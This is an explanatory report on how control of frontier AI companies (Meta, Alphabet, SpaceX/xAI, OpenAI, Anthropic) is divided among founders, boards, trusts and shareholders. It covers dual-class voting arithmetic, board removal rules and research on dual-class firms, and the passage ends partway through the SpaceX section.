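# Who can command a frontier AI company: founder votes, trusts and boards

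## How control of a company passes from shareholders to the people who run it

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that build the most capable AI models. They include Meta, Alphabet (the parent of Google), SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI and Anthropic. Each is a corporation, which owns its models, computers and money in its own name and acts through people its rules authorise. The five differ in who elects their directors, who can dismiss their chief executive and who can change the charter, the founding document that overrides a company's other internal rules.

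These differences usually have little effect on a company's daily operations. They would matter a great deal if the chief executive told staff to move the firm's best unreleased model and half its computing power to a private project, because they would affect who could stop the order and how fast. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, considered a milder case, asking who decides whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. The answer was not clear from Anthropic's prospectus, the disclosure document for its share sale in November 2026.

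### The chain of authority

Under ordinary company law, shareholders generally elect the directors. The directors, meeting as a board, appoint officers such as the chief executive and finance chief, and can dismiss them. The officers direct the company's staff and allocate its money and computers, within any limits the board has set.

A shareholder with 90% of the votes has no right to phone the data centre and have a training run switched off. The shareholder can instead elect directors who will appoint a chief executive who will give the order. The law textbook Open Casebook says that shareholders do not run the business, although people might like to think they both own and run it.

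OpenAI and Anthropic have both organised their operating companies under Delaware law. Under section 141(a) of the State of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation's business and affairs "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". The words "under the direction of" let a board supervise while officers run the company day to day, as the boards of large companies do. Section 141(a) also allows a charter to give the board's powers to somebody else, so a founder who writes the charter before outsiders buy in has considerable room to depart from the default.

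SpaceX is a Texas corporation, according to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), but every state has an equivalent of Delaware's section 141. SpaceX shows how far a company can depart from the usual chain of control. Only the holders of its ten-vote Class B shares can remove Elon Musk as chief executive or chairman, and Musk controls that vote. In the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk called the provision "not common", since boards usually keep the formal authority to dismiss a chief executive.

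A board that keeps that authority can act within a day if enough directors join a conference call, which Delaware law allows. Under the state's default rules, a majority of all the directors makes a quorum (the minimum attendance for a valid meeting), and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a meeting and three of them can dismiss the chief executive, unless the charter or the bylaws (the company's internal rules) require more. The board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing, so one dissenter can force the others to meet. The statute also lets a board give most of its powers to a committee, even one with a single member, who could then halt or approve a bad order within minutes.

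Shareholders are usually slower. Under section 141(k), the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, or the entire board, with or without a reason. But a listed company typically needs weeks to call a meeting and send out the papers. (A majority holder can move much faster if the charter lets shareholders act by signed consent.)

Some directors have more protection than this. If a charter staggers the board, so that only some seats come up for election each year, shareholders by default need a cause, such as misconduct, to remove a director early. And if a charter lets one class of shares elect particular directors, only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. This second rule is important at Anthropic, where a trust holds a special class of stock. The founders have a majority of the general vote, but they cannot use it to remove the directors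 the trust has elected without cause.

The courts are the final check. Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties of care and loyalty, as the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explains, and officers owe them too. An order that served only the chief executive would probably breach these duties. But a lawsuit generally takes longer than a board meeting, so the chief executive's private project might be finished before a judge rules.

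### Four abilities that make up command

To command a company is to be able to direct its assets to a chosen use, and to keep that ability when others object. Giving an instruction is only part of it. Command comes apart into four abilities:

1. **To give the order.** Staff and systems carry out the instruction without anyone else having to approve it. Chief executives usually hold this ability because the board has delegated it. At OpenAI, Stokel-Walker reports, the chief executive or a designated alternative takes the ultimate decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.
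2. **To survive objection.** Directors, staff or investors say no, and the person who gave the order stays in post with the order still in force. Staff objections weigh less if AI systems can do the work of the people who refuse.
3. **To replace the objectors.** A chief executive can do this to engineers. Doing it to directors takes votes or a right of appointment.
4. **To change the rules or transfer the assets.** This covers amending the charter, merging the company, or selling the models to another company where the old objectors have no say. Some major transactions of this kind need the consent of shareholders as well as the board's approval.

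One person may hold all four, but they can also be divided among different people and institutions. Halyard AI, an invented company, has a hired chief executive and a board of five. A charitable foundation appoints three of the directors and can remove them. Halyard's retired founder chose the other two, and holds shares with 60% of the general votes and a claim on 8% of the profits. Pension funds and a cloud-computing firm hold the other 40% of the votes and a claim on the remaining 92% of the profits.

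On Monday morning the chief executive orders Halyard's best model onto a private project. The order looks normal to the engineers, and they start moving jobs. A director hears of it at noon and gets the whole board onto a call that evening. If three of the five directors vote to dismiss the chief executive and cancel the project, both decisions take effect by midnight. In that case the chief executive had the power to give the order, but not to keep the job or continue the project once a majority of the board objected.

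Now suppose the foundation's three directors like the project. The order stands even if the founder's two directors, the staff and the investors object. The three directors keep this power to override objections until the foundation replaces them, which might take some days because its trustees have to meet first.

The foundation cannot sell the model or rewrite Halyard's charter alone. The board has to propose such a step and the shareholders have to approve it, in a vote where the founder's 60% of the votes is decisive. Yet the founder had no way to stop the order on Monday. The investors, who own nearly all of the profits, never held any of the four abilities.

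### Votes, profits and influence in fact

The position of Halyard's investors is plausible. Voting power is the percentage of all votes that a holder can cast at a shareholder meeting, and economic interest is the percentage of the company's profits and value that the holder owns. In a company with one kind of share, the two are equal, so a holder with 30% of the stock has 30% of the votes. A charter that creates several kinds of share can separate them almost completely.

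Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, says that the company's co-founders vote through a single share that carries just over half of the general votes and no claim on profits. They may own other shares that do have a claim on profits, but these votes do not depend on them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), drawing on the final prospectus, puts Amazon and Google's combined holding at 28% of Anthropic's stock just after the offering, but that stock has no vote on general matters.

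OpenAI has had the same split for years. When its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft was backing the company with billions of dollars but could not tell it what to do, Fortune (2023) reported. In October 2025 OpenAI recapitalized, changing the kinds and amounts of ownership in the company. Microsoft then held a slightly larger stake in the operating company than OpenAI's nonprofit parent did, according to figures in OpenAI's *Our structure*. The nonprofit still appoints every director.

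So money does not determine who has formal control, meaning the powers that the law and a company's documents confer. People can also get their way without formal control, and the best-known case is Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in 2023. The board had the undisputed right to dismiss him and did so. Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal were on their way out. The exact dynamics remain contested, as Stokel-Walker notes. But measured against the four abilities, Altman had control in fact, because he survived objection and saw the objectors replaced without the formal power to bring about either.

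A formal power can also exist that its holders are unlikely to use. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure, raised this concern in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The nonprofit's board can dismiss the directors of the operating company, but at the time the two boards had the same members with one exception, so the power was worth much less because board members would have had to use it on themselves.

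Contracts can also give influence that doesn't show up in a count of votes. Zinner reports that the chip and computing firms that supply Anthropic have contractual rights over when it can draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. An order that needs a lot of computing power might conflict with those rights, but their existence is not evidence that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

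A board can stop only what it knows about, and much of what directors know reaches them through the chief executive's subordinates. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. This rule is sensible in general, but it doesn't help much if the officers are the problem. In the Halyard story, the outcome depended on one director hearing about the order at noon. If the news had taken three weeks to get out, the board's ability to meet by phone the same evening would have made little difference. Outsiders have even less information. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed", because companies have to publish so little about it.

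### Who elects the five boards

Two of the five firms, Anthropic and OpenAI (through its operating company), are public benefit corporations. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and a public purpose stated in its charter. This form adds to the directors' duties but does not determine who elects them.

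As of December 2026, shareholders elect the whole board at Meta and at Alphabet, where the founders' shares carry extra votes. At SpaceX, Class B holders elect 51% of the directors and all shareholders together elect the rest. Musk has enough votes to decide both elections, as the Council of Institutional Investors noted in a letter to the company (CII, 2026). The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent, has the sole power to appoint the directors of OpenAI's operating company. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three in a general vote in which the founders hold a majority. Musk's xAI used to be a private company with its own board. SpaceX acquired it effective February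 2, 2026 and sold shares to the public that June, so xAI is now part of a listed company, and authority over its models and data centres comes from SpaceX's board.

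## Shares with extra votes: Meta and Alphabet

Meta and Alphabet keep the ordinary chain of authority, but their founders hold shares that carry ten votes each, while the shares the public can buy carry one vote or none. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than a seventh of Meta's stock but can outvote all other shareholders combined. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, can do the same at Alphabet, but only if they vote together.

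### How 13% of the shares becomes 60% of the votes

If a founder owns 13 of a company's 100 shares, and those 13 carry ten votes each while the other 87 carry one, the founder has 130 of the 217 votes, or 59.9%.

The same sum works for any company with two kinds of share. Call the founder's fraction of all shares *e* and the number of votes on each founder share *k*. If the whole stock counts as 1, the founder has *ke* votes and everyone else has 1 − *e*, which gives:

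**founder's voting power = ke / (ke + 1 − e)**

The founder has a majority once *ke* is larger than 1 − *e*. Rearranging gives the smallest stake that will do:

**e > 1 / (k + 1)**

A shareholder with one vote per share needs 50% of the shares to hold half the votes. If all other shares carry one vote, a shareholder with ten votes per share needs only 1/11 of the shares, or 9.1%, and one with twenty votes per share needs 4.8%. Some decisions need two-thirds of the votes, which raises the threshold to 2/(*k* + 2) for shares with *k* votes each, or 16.7% for shares with ten votes.

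| Founder's stake | Voting power with ten votes per founder share |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34.5% |
| 9.1% | 50% |
| 13% | 59.9% |
| 16.7% | 66.7% |
| 30% | 81.1% |

The extra votes carry no extra claim to the company's money. If the founder with a 13% stake spends a billion dollars of the company's cash on a personal project and loses it all, the founder bears $130 million of the loss. The other shareholders bear $870 million, though they could not have stopped the spending. Most objections to dual-class shares start from this gap between voting power and financial stake.

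### Sales, non-voting shares and sunset clauses

Super-voting shares usually convert into ordinary one-vote shares when their holder sells them to an outsider, so the buyer usually can't take over the company this way. Selling also reduces the founder's voting power, but gradually. A founder whose ten-vote shares make up 13 of a company's 100 shares could sell three of them and still hold a majority of the votes.

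When several people hold super-voting shares, conversion tends to shift control to whoever sells last. Suppose an early investor in the same company owns ten of the ten-vote shares and the public owns 77 ordinary ones. The founder then has only 42% of the votes. If the investor sells out, those ten shares go from 100 votes to ten, and the founder's voting power rises to 59.9% without the founder buying anything.

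Non-voting shares lower the threshold further. If a fraction *n* of the stock carries no votes, the other shareholders have 1 − *e* − *n* votes between them, and the founder needs (1 − *n*)/(*k* + 1) of the stock. When 45% of the stock has no vote, as at Alphabet, a stake of 5.0% is enough. The company can also keep using non-voting shares to pay staff and buy other firms without diluting the founder's votes.

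A sunset clause is a charter rule that ends the special votes after a set time or an event, such as the founder leaving, dying or falling below a minimum stake. When it takes effect, the founder with 13% of the stock immediately drops from about 60% of the votes to 13%. The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large investors, recommends a limit of seven years. Google first sold shares to the public in 2004 and Facebook, now Meta, in 2012. Neither adopted such a clause, which would have ended their founders' extra votes in 2011 and 2019.

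### Meta: a majority in one person's hands

On April 1, 2026, Zuckerberg had 60.8% of the votes at Meta, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). He controlled 341.8 million of the 342.4 million Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Others held almost all of the 2.196 billion Class A shares, which carry one vote each. His Class B shares made up 13.5% of the total stock, for which the formula gives 60.9% of the votes. This is slightly too high because other people own the remaining Class B shares. The next largest holder, the fund manager BlackRock, had 2.8% of the votes.

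Meta is therefore a controlled company, meaning that a single holder has over half the votes for directors. Stock exchange rules allow it to have fewer independent directors than other listed companies must have, but everyone on its board except Zuckerberg counts as independent under those rules.

Zuckerberg's majority lets him decide the election of every director and remove directors between elections without calling a meeting. Delaware law allows shareholders to act by signed consent unless the charter forbids it. The charter in Meta's *Form 8-K* (2021) forbids it only once the Class B shares have lost their majority of the votes. So in principle Zuckerberg could replace a rebellious board within days by signing a document.

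Mark Zuckerberg cannot rewrite Meta's charter or sell the company with his votes alone, because the board has to propose such steps first. But he can choose a board that will propose them, and his votes are enough to approve them. He can also block them. The holders of Class B shares, voting separately, must agree to any change in the rules on conversion and voting rights. As long as Class B carries at least 35% of the votes, they must also agree to a merger that would end their control or a sale of substantially all the company's assets.

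Zuckerberg cannot by himself remove a member of Meta's independent privacy committee for good-faith privacy work. A 2020 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, required Meta to have the committee. Under the 2021 charter, removing a member for such work takes two-thirds of the votes while the settlement order lasts, and Zuckerberg has 60.8%, about six points too few. The clause protects only a few directors doing one kind of job, but it shows how a regulator can limit a controlling shareholder's power over part of a board without changing the share structure.

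Based on the April figures, Zuckerberg could convert and sell about 110 million shares, nearly a third of his holding, and still have over half the votes. Meta would have to issue 1.2 billion new Class A shares, increasing that class by more than 50%, to dilute him below half the votes.

Even then, outsiders could not quickly replace the directors he had chosen. Once Class B loses its majority, the charter splits the board into three groups with staggered terms, stops shareholders from acting by written consent and lets them dismiss a director only for cause. Such defences are common at companies without a controlling shareholder, and they would protect whoever was in office when the founder's majority ended.

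#### If Zuckerberg leaves or dies

Meta's 2021 charter has no rule that converts Zuckerberg's shares if he stops being chief executive. He could resign, take no part in the business and still choose the board.

Mark Zuckerberg's death would not end the extra votes. According to Meta's warnings to investors, as reproduced by TipRanks, his shares would go to people or entities he has designated. Under the charter, ten-vote shares keep their votes when they pass to a spouse, parents, siblings, children or other descendants, or to trusts and companies set up for them. Those heirs can then pass the shares to their own families on the same terms. The extra votes could therefore last for generations, but if three heirs split the shares equally, each would have only about 20% of the total vote and would need support from others to control the company.

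A charity that receives ten-vote shares from Zuckerberg must agree in advance that they will become ordinary shares when he dies, a condition that doesn't apply to gifts to relatives. As of April 2026 he had pledged 12 million ten-vote shares as security for a loan. Pledged shares don't convert as long as he keeps the right to vote them. A lender who seized and kept them would get one vote per share.

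In 2016 Meta planned to issue non-voting shares so that Zuckerberg could give away most of his fortune while keeping control. The plan also included a departure clause, which would have ended his extra votes at some point after he left the company's leadership. Shareholders sued, and Meta dropped the whole plan in 2017.

#### Redirecting a company toward AI

Zuckerberg's reorganisation of Meta's AI work gives some idea of what his position allows in practice. In June 2025 he put the company's AI teams into a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and hired Alexandr Wang, the head of the data-labelling firm Scale AI, to lead it. Meta had just agreed to buy a 49% stake in Scale AI for about $14.3 billion. In October Meta cut roughly 600 jobs from the unit, and Zuckerberg described it in the quarterly results from Meta (2025) as "off to a great start".

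Meta also roughly doubled its planned capital spending within a year. In January 2025, it planned to spend $60–65 billion that year, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them (Meta, 2025). By January 2026, the plan for the coming year was $115–135 billion. Costs in the last quarter of 2025 were 40% higher than a year earlier, while revenue was 24% higher (Meta, 2026).

In October 2025, Meta's share price fell after investors became alarmed about its AI spending. The fall cut the company's market value by $214 billion, according to a shareholder proposal in its 2026 proxy statement, but Meta continued the spending programme.

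A chief executive without special shares could have started all this, since the board of a large company can approve hiring, reorganisations and data centres without asking shareholders. Meta's directors say they actively oversaw the AI strategy, and they may well have agreed with it. Zuckerberg's extra votes would have mattered if the directors had disagreed, because those votes give him two of the four abilities that make up command: surviving objection and replacing the objectors.

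Mark Zuckerberg still responds to the market. In 2022, after investors objected to his spending on virtual reality and Meta's shares lost more than two-thirds of their value, the company dismissed 11,000 people and started cutting costs. But that was his decision, and investors lacked the votes to force it.

### Alphabet: two founders and a hired chief executive

Alphabet divides its stock into three classes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a financial data vendor, gives the number of shares in each on April 6, 2026:

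| Class | Votes per share | Shares | Part of all stock | Part of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, listed | 1 | 5.82 billion | 48.1% | 41.1% |
| B, unlisted | 10 | 0.84 billion | 6.9% | 58.9% |
| C, listed | 0 | 5.46 billion | 45.0% | 0% |

Class C shares give their owners the same claim on the business as Class A shares, but no vote. Alphabet pays its employees in Class C shares, and in June 2026 shareholders approved another 200 million for this. Each payment slightly reduces the founders' share of the profits but not their share of the votes. If each Class C share had one vote, Page and Brin would together have roughly 40% of the votes instead of a majority.

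Page and Brin currently hold a majority of Alphabet's votes between them. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists Page with 27.4% and Brin with 25.3%, a total of 52.7%. Their economic interest is far smaller. Alphabet's *SEC Form 4* (2026), filed in February, shows Brin with about 360 million non-voting shares. Together with the voting stock he held in April, that comes to about 5.9% of the company. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, which reproduces a shareholder proposal, puts the two founders' combined ownership at less than 11%.

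Page and Brin together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, but neither has a majority alone. Suppose Page wanted to replace the board and Brin objected. Page would start with 27.4% of the votes and need more than 22.6 points from the other shareholders, who hold 47.3%. He would have to win nearly half of their votes in public, while Brin argued against him. Brin would need slightly more if their positions were reversed. If both men support an order, they don't need other shareholders' votes, because together they can elect and remove the whole board.

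The balance is also fragile. Class B holders can convert their shares at any time, and if Brin alone converted about a quarter of his, the pair's joint majority would be gone. (Page's percentage would go up a little, because the total number of votes would fall.)

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of both Alphabet and Google, has held office for years with almost no votes. In April 2026 he had 227,560 Class A shares and no Class B shares, which gave him about 0.002% of the total votes. He directs the models, the data centres and the staff because the board appointed him. The directors face election every year, and shareholders can remove them with or without cause. Pichai could not replace directors who objected to his orders, but if both founders objected, they could replace directors who protected him.

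A sudden grab for the company's assets would be harder at Alphabet than at Meta, because a chief executive acting alone would have no votes, and one founder acting alone would have no majority and would not be giving the daily orders. Pichai, or a successor, could do it together with Page and Brin. All three are directors and the only members of the board's executive committee, a standing committee that has no independent members and did not meet in 2025.

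Alphabet also requires its audit committee, which consists of independent directors, to approve any transaction in which a founder has a significant interest. The committee reviewed the rent that Alphabet charges an airship company linked to Brin for hangar space, about $8.4 million over the fifteen months to March 2026, and judged the terms fair. The rule works well for rents, but it depends on somebody recognising that a transaction needs approval, which is less likely if a founder's private project runs on the company's own computers under an internal name.

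### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, tried to get out of this chain of command. Its founders thought that a single company should not control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. They negotiated with Google for years for a separate legal structure, and among the options they considered was the structure nonprofit groups use.

In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal that the talks had failed. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had told staff the month before that the effort was over. A board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

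DeepMind had little to bargain with. Alphabet owned all of its shares, so it could choose DeepMind's directors and refuse any change to its constitution. DeepMind also depended on Alphabet for money, and in 2019 Alphabet wrote off about £1.1 billion of its debts. Hassabis and his colleagues could threaten to leave, which was serious because they were a small group of researchers with scarce skills, but that wasn't enough to win legal independence.

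In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models. Hassabis has considerable influence over the models, but his formal authority comes from Pichai and the board. A laboratory that wants independence has the best chance of getting it before it sells its shares, when the buyer still needs its consent.

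### How outside shareholders vote

Investors ask both companies every year to move to one vote per share, and the proposals fail each time. At Meta, the investment firm NorthStar Asset Management wants the board to phase out the special voting rights within about seven years. NorthStar (2026) argued in April that the structure had "insulated management from accountability", citing two court verdicts against Meta in one week of March 2026.

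Meta's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that on May 27, 2026 shareholders cast 1.313 billion votes for the proposal and 3.648 billion against, so 26.5% were in favour. Meta doesn't give separate results for each class of share, but subtracting Zuckerberg's votes gives an estimate of how the other shareholders voted. He controlled 3.419 billion votes, more than twice as many as all the votes in favour, so nearly all of his must have been against. Without them, there were about 229 million votes against, and support among the other shareholders was about 85%. NorthStar put the equivalent figure for 2025 at 88%.

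The same method works for other items on the ballot. A proposal that Meta publish vote results by share class, which would make this subtraction unnecessary, failed despite getting about 65% of the outside vote. John Elkann, a director since 2024, won re-election easily by the official count, although about 55% of the votes not held by Zuckerberg went against him.

Support for equal voting at Alphabet has barely changed in three years. It received 31.1% of the votes at the meeting on June 5, 2026, compared with 30.6% in 2025 and 30.7% in 2023, the last calculated from the totals in Alphabet's *2023 Annual Meeting of Stockholders* (2023).

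Estimates of outside support at Alphabet depend on who counts as an outsider. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates 95.9% by assuming that every Class B share voted against the proposal and excluding them all. But Page and Brin own only about 89% of Class B, and excluding only their votes puts support at about 79%. Support among ordinary investors is probably closer to the higher figure, because the remaining Class B holders include long-standing directors and other insiders who have reasons to side with the founders. On either estimate, a large majority of the people who provided most of the money want the structure to end.

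Both proposals are requests to the board, which may decline them even if they win the vote. A change to Meta's voting rights would also need the separate consent of Class B shareholders, which means Zuckerberg's consent. Meta's directors reply that the structure lets them focus on the long term and that "various studies", which they do not name, show it does not hinder performance.

### What founders do with their extra votes

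Research on this question goes back decades, and not all of it supports the view of Meta's board. In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick compiled a comprehensive list of US dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. Insiders at these firms had on average roughly 60% of the votes and 40% of the claim on profits. Because the two percentages varied from firm to firm, they could separately estimate the effect of each on a firm's value, which they measured by comparing its market price with the book value of its assets.

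Firms were worth more when insiders had a right to a larger share of the profits, and less when insiders held a larger share of the votes. This pattern could reflect which firms adopt dual-class shares, since a founder with a weak business might be especially keen to lock in control. To account for this, Gompers and his colleagues used features that predict a dual-class listing but have no obvious link to later value, such as whether the company bears a person's name. The estimated effects stayed about the same size but became less precise, so chance is harder to rule out.

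In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009), Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie studied how value might be lost at US firms from about the same period. They examined what changed as the gap between insiders' votes and insiders' ownership widened, using stock prices to judge decisions. For example, when a firm's cash holdings rise, its market value should rise too, and the size of that increase shows how much investors expect to benefit from the money.

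At companies with a wider gap between controllers' voting power and their economic stake, investors put a lower value on each extra dollar of cash, and capital spending added less to the value of the firm. Chief executives were paid more, and managers more often made acquisitions that lowered their company's share price when announced. This pattern is consistent with the idea that controllers spend other people's money less carefully. It is harder to explain away than a low valuation alone because it appears across four kinds of decision.

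By contrast, Jay Ritter's data on new listings show that buyers of dual-class companies have, on average, done better than buyers of companies with one class of shares. Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, tracks US companies that have gone public since 1980 and their shares' returns over the next three years.

The two findings can both be true. If investors expect a founder to waste some of their money, they pay less for the shares, and a share bought cheaply can earn a good return even when the company is worth less than it could have been. Valuations are therefore a better guide to the size of the damage than returns, which depend on whether the company did better or worse than buyers expected. It also matters which companies adopt the structure, because founders with the most promising companies have the most power to demand extra votes, and a few enormous successes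 can lift an average.

Neither kind of evidence transfers easily to the present Meta. At the firms that Gompers and his colleagues listed, insiders' share of the votes was on average 1.5 times their share of ownership. Zuckerberg's share of the votes is 4.5 times his share of ownership. If the effect grows with that gap, the averages understate it for Meta. But most of the listed firms were newspapers, broadcasters and family businesses of the 1990s, whose problems may have little in common with an AI developer's.

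The studies offer hardly any guidance on a grab for political power. They measure the average harm to shareholders over hundreds of ordinary decisions. If a founder used a company's models to help a political ally take control of a government, and the new rulers rewarded the company with contracts and weak regulation, its share price could rise. The founder's control would then look like a success by the studies' measure. The averages also can't reflect a kind of event that never happened in the sample. A narrower finding about behaviour still applies, which is that people with many votes and a small stake seem more willing to use the company for their own purposes.

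### Should the extra votes expire?

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel accept that a founder's control may be worth having when a company is young, but they argue against control without an end date. A founder who understood the market best at 30 may not understand it at 60, when technology has changed and better leaders are available. They point to Sumner Redstone, who still controlled the media company Viacom in his nineties, with about 80% of the votes and a small part of the stock, while courts heard arguments about whether he was mentally competent.

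Bebchuk and Kastiel explain why such a founder is unlikely to give up the structure voluntarily, even once it does more harm than good. Suppose equal voting would add $100 billion to Meta's value. Zuckerberg would get about $13.5 billion of that and lose control of the company. If control is worth more to him than that, he will refuse, and the other shareholders will go without their $86.5 billion. The problem gets worse if the controller sells shares over time, because his part of any gain shrinks while he keeps his voting majority. They propose a sunset clause, which would end the structure after a fixed period unless shareholders unconnected to the controller vote to extend it.

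Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani give the best reply in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). They argue that founders often see value in a plan that they cannot prove to anyone else. Investors who can't tell a brilliant long-term project from a foolish one may stop both, so the founder needs control that investors cannot take back. Setting an end date for that control brings the problem back, because a founder in the sixth year of a seven-year term would have good reason to avoid any project that looks bad until its tenth year. Investors also knew the terms when they bought their shares, and presumably paid a price that reflected them. Although 13.5% of Meta is a small fraction, it is worth well over $100 billion, so its owner has a strong motive not to ruin the company.

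This is a good argument for letting a founder carry out his plans, and AI development may be the kind of long, expensive bet that Goshen and Hamdani have in mind. But the argument is a much weaker defence of Meta's actual charter, because the founder's vision can't justify votes he keeps after leaving the company, or votes that pass to relatives who may have no vision for it. The appeal to informed buyers is also weak here, because people who bought Facebook shares in 2012 were investing in a social network, and neither they nor Zuckerberg could have known that the votes would one day decide who controls a frontier AI developer.

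## One controlling owner: Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Elon Musk, because the company's charter reserves that decision for a class of shares that he controls. His position is more secure than that of Mark Zuckerberg, whom Meta's directors could dismiss as chief executive, although he could replace them soon afterwards. SpaceX now owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models, so its charter also determines who controls xAI.

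### How xAI became part of SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation. The company had no outside investors yet, so only the founders had to agree to this structure. Under Nevada law, generally only a company's own directors and shareholders can enforce the directors' duty to society, so the public could not sue if xAI ignored it.

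By May 2024 xAI had dropped this status, CNBC reported in August 2025, citing Nevada state records. The change needed approval from two-thirds of each class of stock, so investors holding just over a third of any class could have blocked it. The status was a weak check, but it was the only part of xAI's legal form that protected anyone besides shareholders. The change attracted little notice for more than a year.

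On March 28, 2025, xAI acquired X Holdings, the owner of the social network X. A merger generally needs the approval of both boards and of shareholders with a majority of the votes. Musk was a shareholder, director and officer of both companies, and SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of June 3, describes them as "entities under common control". Merging companies usually have separate owners, so either side can reject a bad price, but this deal lacked that protection.

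SpaceX acquired xAI, effective February 2, 2026. Both companies' boards and shareholders had a formal say, but Musk controlled both companies. xAI's top board lost its final authority, and xAI's other investors became minority owners of SpaceX, a rocket company. xAI also came under SpaceX's board, which had some prominent outsiders, including Donald Harrison, a senior executive at Google, which competes with xAI.

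The merger also removed a financial check. While the companies were separate, SpaceX's board could refuse to pay for xAI's data centres, or demand something in return. Now that spending is part of an internal budget. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees three leases under which an xAI subsidiary is to pay $20.2 billion for computing equipment.

SpaceX's shares began trading on June 12, 2026. The company's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) had confirmed the offer price of $135 the day before. The listing required board approval and a new charter, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, had to let the registration take effect. The SEC checks that a company has disclosed its governance properly but doesn't judge whether that governance is wise. New investors who objected to the terms could only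 decline to buy the shares.

### Two figures for one holding

SpaceX has two classes of common stock in circulation. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. The charter also authorises 10 billion non-voting Class C shares, none of which were outstanding after the listing. SpaceX can issue new Class B shares only to Musk, his family and certain entities the charter permits.

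Press reports have given Musk 82.4% of SpaceX's votes and 48.4% of its stock. The voting figure comes from the preliminary prospectus, which put it at 82.3% if the banks running the sale used their full option to buy extra shares. SpaceX (2026) announced that they did. The stock figure comes from an August regulatory filing that gave his holding on June 30, according to Reuters' *Musk discloses 48.4pc stake in SpaceX in regulatory filing* (2026).

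The 48.4% figure includes 350 million shares that Musk had options to buy but had not bought, because US disclosure rules count shares as owned if the holder can buy them within 60 days. The 82.3% figure excludes those shares. Both figures include 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he can vote now but will keep only if SpaceX meets certain targets.

| Shares counted as Musk's | Number | Part of all stock | Part of all votes |
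|---|---|---|---|
| Including options | 6.42 billion | 48.4% | 84.4% |
| Shares he can vote now | 6.07 billion | 46.1% | 82.3% |
| Excluding restricted shares | 4.77 billion | 40.2% | 77.9% |

The top row takes its stock figure from the August filing and its vote figure from the prospectus, which uses a slightly different share count. The other percentages are calculated from the share numbers in the prospectus, with the extra shares added. The bottom row leaves the restricted shares out of the totals as well.

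Musk's economic interest is therefore between 40% and 46%, depending on how one treats the restricted shares. Most of them vest only if SpaceX reaches market values of up to $7.5 trillion and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. The rest depend on data centres in space. These targets may be decades away, but the restricted shares already carry about a fifth of the votes at SpaceX. Musk would still have a large majority of the votes without them.

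Issuing more Class A shares would hardly threaten that majority. SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, for $60 billion in its own stock. The purchase reduced Musk's share of the votes by less than one percentage point, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026). Even if SpaceX issued every Class A share its charter allows, he would still have about 57% of the common stock's votes.

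### Who can remove Musk

Only Class B holders can remove Musk as a director, chief executive or chairman, and he holds 91.6% of Class B. Wang and Binnie, reporting for Reuters in April 2026 on an excerpt from the filing, wrote that a removal would effectively be a vote by Musk on himself. Officials who oversee public investment funds objected to this in a letter covered by Fortune (2026).

Class B holders elect 51% of the board, rounded up, which came to five of the eight seats at the listing. They can dismiss those five directors with or without cause. Musk also has enough votes to dismiss the other three. He can act by signing a written consent, without calling a meeting or giving notice.

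Suppose Musk ordered half of xAI's computers moved to a private project. The other directors could vote to cancel the project, since the board still has authority over the business, but they could not dismiss him. He could remove all of them the same day, appoint replacements and have the new board restore his order. Their objection might delay the project by a day, and would make the dispute harder to hide.

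Musk could also change the rules more easily than Zuckerberg can, because Musk's 82% of the votes would be enough even for a decision that required two-thirds. The Class B holders can also veto changes to their own rights, as well as certain mergers and sales.

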